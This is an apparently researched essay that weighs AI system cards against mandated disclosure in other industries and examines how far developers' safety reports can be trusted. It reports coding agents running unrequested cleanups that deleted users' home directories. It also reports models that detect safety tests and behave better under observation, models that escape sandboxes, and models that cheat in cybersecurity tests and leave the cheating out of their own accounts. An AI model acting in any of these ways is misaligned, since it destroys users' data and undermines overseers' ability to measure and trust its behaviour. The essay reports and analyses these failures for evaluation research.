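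The warning most likely reached a small minority of users and gave even them too little information to act on. Guillemot's experience in August suggests that awareness of the danger isn't enough either. He lost his files while Claude was testing a script meant to make deletions safer. The test correctly identified the home directory as off-limits, but the cleanup afterward deleted it because the script used the same variable name for both. He had no daily backup, though he recovered most of the data from other records.

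### Did the card speed up the diagnosis?

OpenAI's explanation came quickly, six days after Shumer's loss and three days after his post of July 13. The company's earlier work may have helped. It had already found that Sol took destructive actions, and it had a monitor that could recognise them and staff working on the problem. But its engineers would have had all of this even if the company had not published its findings.

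Publication helped outsiders somewhat. By July 15, the day before Sottiaux's post, Ticong could report that OpenAI had documented similar behaviour in its own tests. Without the card, it would have been much easier to dismiss three developers with screenshots as careless users, particularly as one of them had turned off the protections. The card also made it hard for OpenAI to claim surprise. 鹭羽 reported indignantly that the company had known about the problem and released the model anyway. Such coverage may have pressured OpenAI to act, although a viral post about an erased Mac would have done so anyway.

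OpenAI's card described a model that read its instructions too permissively, but it did not contain Sottiaux's specific diagnosis, which was a mistake with a folder name. The two problems can combine. In Kudish's case, overreach explains why Sol started a cleanup that nobody wanted, and a wrong path explains why the cleanup hit his home directory. An engineer who had only the card would have had good reason to look for unrequested cleanups, but no particular reason to look at $HOME. To find the path mistake, she would have needed the commands that Codex had run on users' machines.

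The public timeline also suggests that the losses did more than the disclosure to prompt the repair. Twenty days passed between the preview card and Sottiaux's statement, and for most of that time OpenAI's public position was that it was working on the behaviour for "future models". Within a few days of the complaints, it promised changes to the existing product. OpenAI may already have been preparing these safeguards, but the prospect of publishing the weakness had not led it to add them before release.

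### Experiments on warnings to chatbot users

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in July 2026 without the system card, but they have run controlled experiments on a simpler question, whether people rely less on a chatbot's answers when warned that the answers may be wrong.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 participants either to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or to estimate quantities from pictures. The participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the final answer. These measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. A warning can also make people more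 suspicious of good answers. In some conditions, participants became more confident after they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice.

The wording of a warning matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A system card's statement that a problem occurs at low absolute rates is even more impersonal.

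Warnings seem to work best when they point to the specific information that is likely to be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare products using an AI search tool that sometimes gave false information. Participants relied too much on the false answers. In a follow-up experiment, some participants saw colours that marked how confident the model was in parts of its answer. These participants spotted far more of the errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures, such as how they used the tool, hardly changed.

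These experiments tested warnings under favorable conditions. Participants saw the warning beside the answer, the task had a correct solution, and they had time to reconsider before anything happened. Codex users had only a general warning in a long document, and when an agent deletes a folder, they have no answer to review first. For them, the closest equivalent to a highlighted error would be a confirmation prompt that names the folder.

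## What has compulsory disclosure achieved in other industries?

Nobody has measured whether system cards prevent harm. But governments have long made restaurants, water suppliers, mines and other businesses publish their failings, and economists have checked whether people then got ill, injured or robbed less often.

Harm rises and falls for many reasons, so it isn't enough to look at one place before and after a new rule. Many of these studies instead take the change in harm where the rule applied and subtract the change over the same period where it didn't:

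effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without the rule).

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if harm would have changed by the same amount in both places without the rule. The best-known study of disclosure probably did not meet this condition.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a local television station in Los Angeles County caused a scandal by showing hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their letter grades. Inspectors had been checking restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

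Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that the hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They concluded that the grades had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, compared with the rest of California.

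This became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study came out in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the study's result on illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues also believed the result at first. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuate a great deal. Even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in their trial. They collected many more years of data to find out why Los Angeles had been different.

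Ho and colleagues found that a large salmonella outbreak, mostly due to contamination at a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they covered the decline but not the peak. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's model on Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect.

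The model had a flaw as well. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. But their equation assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed a single trend outside Los Angeles, and in the rest of Southern California the two moved in opposite directions. The figures below are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%. The first bracket compares foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, and the second does the same for other digestive illness:

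(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01.

The effect is practically zero. If one instead assumes a shared trend of −0.05 for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles, as the original equation did, the answer becomes

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29,

which is a fall of about a quarter. (Ho and colleagues give 0.02 and −0.28, since they did not round the inputs.) When they kept the rest of the whole state as the comparison, part of the effect survived this correction. It became statistically indistinguishable from zero once they added campylobacter, another very common cause of food poisoning, to the list of illnesses.

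In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the comparison with the rest of California, but reported that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but to explain the result, the effect there would have to be about as large as in Los Angeles, and salmonella cases had started falling well before 1998. Another response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found that adding only two earlier years of data removed the effect.

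We therefore don't know whether fewer people got sick because of the grades. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and nobody else in the exchange overturned them. Restaurants apparently cared about their grades and may well have become cleaner.

### Water, mines and workplaces

The evidence from drinking water is better. In a 1998 rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required community water systems to give their customers an annual report on water quality. *The Impact of the Right to Know* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied the effect in Massachusetts, where larger suppliers had to mail the report directly to customers. The requirement reduced severe health violations by 40–57%, according to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules.

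A violation of a water standard doesn't necessarily make anyone ill. Suppliers might also have concentrated on the violations that customers would notice most and neglected others. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) looked for evidence of this in violations from 1990 to 2001 and found none. They again found a significant reduction in violations, which lasted at least four years.

Why this worked is unclear, because households usually can't switch water suppliers. Baker and colleagues found no sign that suppliers' responses varied with their customers' demographic or political characteristics. One might expect such variation if customers' complaints to local politicians were driving the change. Perhaps managers didn't want to mail thousands of people an admission that they had broken the law.

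Mines offer an unusually clean test of publicity, because their safety records were already public. The Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat those records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13%. An earlier version of the 2016 study put both declines at about 11%.

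The mines also became less productive. This cost their owners money, but it makes the result more believable, since a company that only manipulated its injury figures would have had no reason to dig more slowly. Share prices moved when citations became public, which suggests that investors had not been looking at the regulator's records before. The main doubt is that SEC-registered companies differ from other mine owners and may have had other reasons to become more careful at the time.

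In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever a company's safety violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. OSHA sent these to local media and trade publications, as Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* describes. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved about as badly as one fined $39,000, but only the former gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. After a press release, other facilities complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

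Johnson thinks employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. If so, the effect may depend on strong unions and on local newspapers that print the releases. An American Economic Association article on the study noted that both have declined. Some employers may also have learned mainly that OSHA was inspecting and fining companies like theirs. In that case, the press releases worked partly by publicizing enforcement, and would have done much less if OSHA had no power to fine anyone.

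### Letters about stolen data

American states also require companies to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. A customer who gets such a letter can watch her bank account, and a company that wants to avoid sending these letters may protect its data better. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft due to data breaches by 6.1% on average.

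That effect is modest and uncertain. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that an early version of the study had found a fall of just 2%, and the draft the researchers presented in 2008 found no statistically significant effect. The blog Emergent Chaos, in *Please read more carefully*, objected to a headline that took this as proof that the laws had failed, because the data might be too poor to show an effect. Many victims never file a complaint, and those who do often don't know how the thief got their details. Corporate breaches also caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so even a law that ended all breaches would have left most of the problem.

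*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as "far from settled". Kesari argues in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that researchers have wrongly treated these laws as one policy. Some states make companies notify regulators as well as customers, and states differ in who can enforce the law. An average over all the laws could therefore hide some that work among many that don't.

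### Surgeons and the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery. The cards were meant to steer patients towards better hospitals and push the worse ones to improve. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2002) studied elderly patients across the country who were at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation. A study of surgical patients alone would have missed anyone whom a surgeon had turned away.

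Doctors and hospitals responded to report cards partly by choosing their patients. Hospitals offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover, according to a summary from the University of Bristol. The cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the cards led to more spending on care and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. They limited this conclusion to the short run, so hospitals may have improved more in later years.

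For example, a surgeon might operate on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 severely ill patients, of whom 12% die. She can expect 1.8 + 1.2 = 3 deaths among the 100 patients. If she turns the severely ill away, her death rate drops from 3% to 2%, though her skill hasn't changed. If 20% of those she turned away die under a weaker treatment, total expected deaths rise to 1.8 + 2 = 3.8. Statisticians can adjust death rates for hard cases, but a surgeon who examines a patient will often notice dangers that the adjustment leaves out.

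### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, think compulsory disclosure is usually a mistake. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is politically easy, companies have little incentive to do it well, and the public can't use what it gets. Each document may be reasonable by itself, but nobody has time to read all the loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy policies they are given. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) summed up his view by saying that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

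Compulsory disclosure can do harm if it leaves a government feeling that it has dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue that policymakers should decide which problems need regulation and then look for something that would help.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that the forms are badly designed, and that people can use information if it is as simple, comparable and well placed as the grade in a restaurant window. According to Ho and colleagues, even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles study as a symbol of what simplification could do, though they later doubted its "sensational" result on illness. That result was the best evidence for the defenders' reply, but it has been discredited.

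*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, examined the effect of posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive another. The study didn't measure illness, but it suggests that both customers and restaurants respond to well-placed warnings.

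The mines' disclosures and the press releases are a better answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because neither relied on ordinary consumers reading them. Investors noticed the mines' records, and employers read about a neighbour's fine. Even if almost nobody reads disclosures, some may still work if they worry whoever has to publish the bad news, or competitors who might be next.

### What separates success from failure

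Five conditions seem to matter for compulsory disclosure: the measure is standard, someone other than the discloser verifies the figure, readers can choose an alternative, the discloser can fix the fault, and a penalty is tied to the figure.

| Rule | Standard measure | Who verifies it | Can the reader go elsewhere? | Can the discloser fix the fault? | Penalty besides publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
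| Restaurant grades | Yes | County inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher scores; effect on illness unproven |
| Water reports | Yes | Regulators, in part | Rarely | Usually | Yes | Fewer violations |
| Mine records | Yes | Government inspectors, for citations | Investors can | Yes, at some cost | Yes | Fewer citations and injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Yes | OSHA | Workers, sometimes | Yes | Yes | Better compliance, fewer injuries |
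| Data-breach letters | No | Usually nobody | Rarely | Partly | Varies by state | Small, uncertain fall in identity theft |
| Surgery report cards | Yes | State agencies | Sometimes | Partly | None tied to the figure | Worse health for sicker patients |

Six cases are too few to test five conditions properly, and they cover only rules that somebody found worth studying. Still, whether readers have an alternative seems to matter less than one would expect, since water suppliers improved without facing much competition. Penalties seem to matter more, since in every case with clear improvements, the published figure recorded a breach of a rule that a regulator already enforced. Disclosure seems to have made existing regulation work better, but that isn't evidence that it can replace regulation.

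Whether a company can fix a fault affects how it responds to pressure. A restaurant with a bad grade can clean its kitchen. A surgeon can do little to lower a very sick patient's risk of dying, but she can easily avoid operating on him.

### How system cards compare

System cards are poorly standardized because developers largely choose their own tests. This makes results hard to compare and omissions harder to notice. Jin and Leslie found that restaurant grades did almost as much good in cities where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. One explanation is that diners who know every restaurant has a grade will be suspicious of an empty window. (Jin and Leslie cautioned that the restaurants may instead have expected display to become compulsory.) Readers of a system card don't know which results to expect, so a missing test arouses less suspicion.

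Verification of AI disclosures is also weak. Health inspectors grade restaurants and OSHA writes its own press releases, but AI developers mostly test their own models and write up the results. Even official grades can be unreliable, as Ho had earlier found in New York, because restaurant inspectors differed so much from one another. AI testers could easily disagree as much if they used different prompts or gave a model different tools.

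Deployers can sometimes switch models, much as investors can sell shares in a mine, but employees often can't, like households with only one water supplier. Other people never had a choice. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients whose records they steal may never have used the model.

Some faults are harder to fix than others. Making a model resist every jailbreak, for example, is much harder than adding a check on deletions to Codex. Developers under pressure over the harder faults may do what the surgeons did and improve the figure in other ways, such as choosing easier tests or training the model to do well on the published ones. A better score would then be very weak evidence of safety in ordinary use.

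System cards differ most from the successful cases in the penalties for what they disclose. A water supplier that reports a violation has exceeded a legal limit, and a company in an OSHA press release has already been fined. When OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than its predecessor at avoiding overwrites, no legal limit on overwriting existed. For most of the numbers in a system card, a bad result can lead to little more than lost customers and criticism from journalists.

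On these criteria, system cards look more like data-breach letters than mine-safety records. They have the advantage of coming out when a model is released, before most of the harm, whereas a breach letter arrives after the theft. But someone who receives a breach letter learns that the problem affects her personally, which she can't learn from a system card.

### Harms too rare to count

All these studies measure frequent events. Los Angeles County had more than 22,000 restaurants at the end of 1998, and inspectors visited each about twice a year. Mines accumulate citations and injuries every month. With so many events, a regulator can publish a track record and a researcher can see whether it improves.

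Even then, it is hard to detect an effect. Los Angeles County averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and a single outbreak was enough to mislead two careful economists and, for over 15 years, much of their field. The feared catastrophes from AI, such as an attack with an engineered virus, have no comparable record at all. Suppose that such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that disclosure halves this to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

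0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% without disclosure, and 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95% with it.

A decade without an incident would therefore be almost no evidence of whether disclosure had worked, even if it had halved the risk. Without a track record to report, a system card can offer only indirect evidence, such as how well the model answers questions about viruses.

There are also too few AI developers for the usual comparisons. Jin and Leslie could follow thousands of restaurants, and Christensen and colleagues could compare mines that had the new duty with mines that didn't. AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers. Most of them publish system cards, and they all change their models every few months, so there is no good control group.

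The analogy works much better for common failures, such as coding agents deleting files users wanted to keep. If every developer had to publish how often this happens per 10,000 sessions, using the same definition and letting an outsider check the logs, customers would have something close to a mine's safety record. Researchers could see whether the rate fell faster after publication began.

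## How far can outsiders rely on system cards?

Most readers of a system card have only the developer's account of what it tested and found. They can rely on that account only if the developer published enough for them to judge it, and if the tests would have caught a problem if there was one.

### How much developers publish

The broadest survey of what AI companies make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people build other products on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers one piece of information, and a company gets a point if it has disclosed enough about it. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went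 into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover how people use it. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested the risks of their flagship model before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' capabilities. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities because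 good results help sell a model, while disclosing risks can help someone sue them.

The average scores of 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were scored for the first time and did badly, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

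The index measures how much a developer discloses, so a developer could earn nearly full marks by thoroughly describing a dangerous model. Only five of the 100 indicators concern risks and how the developer tested for them, and a developer gets the same credit for naming its cloud provider as for testing its model before release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to judging quality. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The grades average the experts' opinions, and each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little. But even the best companies did not impress the experts, who had the developers'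 own documents and survey answers.

### From a test score to a conclusion

In the spring of 2025, the weakest part of the leading developers' reports was the step from test results to conclusions about risk. For example, in its report on o3, a model released that April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they could not yet do so. As evidence, OpenAI gave the results of four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On three of them, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded from these scores that o3 could not yet give novices that help, or what scores would have led it to conclude otherwise.

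There may have been a good explanation. Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that answers written questions well does not necessarily provide what a novice lacks. But OpenAI did not make this argument, so readers could not evaluate it. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) similarly complained that the industry's leaders usually left out the reasoning that connected a test to the risk it was supposed to measure.

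A more direct test is a human uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. These trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in December that one of the three top-rated companies had not included one in its latest round of risk assessment.

Later reports are longer and cover more. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was praising OpenAI for its outside testing and Anthropic for its efforts to get its models to perform at their best in tests of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's risk reports also contain the kind of explicit argument that the o3 report lacked.

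Outsiders have less reason to rely on a system card when the developer has no good way to measure what it needs to know. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that extra safeguards were needed only if such a model could also work independently for long periods. Based on "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess the ability. The decision about safeguards therefore rested on an estimate that outsiders could not check.

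Outsiders need a lot of supporting material to check even a simple claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer that says its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a standard test. To evaluate this, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for what counts as a refusal, the scoring guide and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and don't explain why 94% should be good enough.

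Readers can generally trust a developer's reports of its model's weaknesses more than its reports of strengths, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. For example, readers had little reason to doubt OpenAI when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than its predecessor at avoiding overwrites. The exception is a reported danger that also helps sell the model. A company that describes its model as alarmingly good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good at programming.

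### Three reports against one checklist

Researchers have examined these reports most systematically in the area of chemical and biological weapons. They used a standard called *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues. It lists what a reader needs to know about a test, such as how many questions it has, who graded the answers, how human experts did and what result would have led to a different conclusion. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

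Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and all three then discussed the disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but only eight were fully met by any. No report came close to combining the best practice of all three.

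| What the reader gets | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for the best-documented test | 11 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 19 |
| Human experts' scores on a virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margins of error on that test | No | No | Yes |
| A sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of how testers got the model to perform | No | No | No |
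| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Documentation also varied within a single report. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out experts' scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini. Google DeepMind may still have been right that the model did not yet reliably help with the hardest steps, but the company's chart made the result look much less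 worrying than the fuller comparison does.

Small differences in how a test is run can also hide progress. On the virology test, OpenAI had o3 choose one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier version probably could no longer distinguish the two models. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was hardly at fault, but someone who read only the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

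For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, outsiders can't tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or plan a difficult procedure. OpenAI had earlier dealt with this problem by publishing questions with the dangerous details blacked out.

The comparison covers only three reports, all from companies that already disclosed more than most. The reports date from the first half of 2025, long before the current generation of models. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, and they accept that others might score some items differently. A better score would mean only that a report gives experts enough information to judge whether a test is any good.

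### Why a good result can mislead

Even if a developer reports everything on the checklist, a reassuring result can still be wrong because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and it includes writing good prompts, providing the right tools and allowing enough time. In 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its older models on a set of AI research tasks. METR had previously scored the same model at 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but it did not explain why they were so far apart.

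The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, based on one attempt per task. It later allowed for several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72. If a model has a probability p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

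A model that succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 80% is the relevant figure for a hacker who can easily tell whether an attack has worked.

Tests of dangerous capabilities give a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that passes can do the task, but one that fails may be incapable, or the testers may have missed a technique that thousands of users will soon find.

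The tested version may also differ from the released one. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they sometimes test an earlier checkpoint because the final one isn't ready. Further training can make the model more capable or change how it behaves. A developer that wants to give outside testers plenty of time may have to give them an early version.

Tests of a model's behaviour have another problem: the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model does something destructive in 5% of ordinary sessions. If it recognises 60% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of

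0.40 × 5% = 2%.

If its successor recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though the danger to users has not changed. A developer could honestly publish both figures and present the drop as an improvement.

It is common for models to recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models could detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% on the lab's measure of this awareness. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that Anthropic attaches a similar caveat to its own results.

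Tests can still be informative when models sometimes recognise them. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the rate of escapes fell from 39% for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If recognition explained the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 must have held back only because it suspected a test in about 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have escaped. That seems high, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI based its simulation for GPT-5.6 on its staff's real coding sessions, which presumably look much more like ordinary work than invented scenarios do.

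Cheating by models also distorts test results. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules to reach the goal in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A score obtained by cheating may overstate a model's skill at the intended task. When testers asked the models what they had done, the answers often left out the cheating, so testers have to read the logs.

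A model that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,800 tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 600. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail more than 1,600 times daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

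Redwood Research had doubts about OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text because the evidence could not rule out damage that appears only rarely. Evidence about alignment often has the same limit. It can be quite good at showing that a model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker at showing that the model wouldn't misbehave in a new, high-stakes situation.

### Missing cards, late cards and rushed tests

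Companies release many models without publishing any safety results. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute examined in mid-2025, only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological threats and cyberattacks and found the results acceptable, but it did not publish them.

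There has been some progress since the 2025 transparency index, in which Grok 3 was one of the two lowest scorers. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had a result at or before launch. The count probably overstates the problem somewhat, since the 857 releases must include many minor models, and some date from a time when hardly anyone published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have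 run tests privately. But it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and counting minor models doesn't affect that finding.

A system card published after a model's release is better than none, but the first users start without it. They are often the most eager and least cautious, and they may have given the model access to their files and built it into their products before the card appears.

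Legal duties should make missing and late documents rarer. California now requires every developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful, to publish a transparency report at or before release. The contents listed by the National Law Review are quite basic, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. The EU's experience with another required document, the training data summary, suggests that compliance will be patchy. After enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing.

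Outside testers could make up for some of the weaknesses in developers' own tests, but they need time. Chris Canal, the head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent testers used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. This is one executive's account and won't match every tester's experience, but five days is very little time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, let alone investigate a strange result. When a card mentions an outside test, readers need to know how long the test lasted.

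Developers also control much of what outside testers can say. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that some testers could publish freely after a model's release if they had tested the public version, while others needed its approval because they had worked under a confidentiality agreement. It also said that it agreed on excerpts for its system cards with the testers but had the final say on what went in. A tester's favourable finding in a card may be accurate, but readers cannot assume that they would have seen an unfavourable one. Independent audits with guaranteed access would help with this problem.

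### Open-weight models

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Good documentation matters more for these models because the developer can't add a safeguard to copies that other people already have. People who download these models often train them further and share the results.

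*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of these models, 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had some safety-specific content, and only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses.

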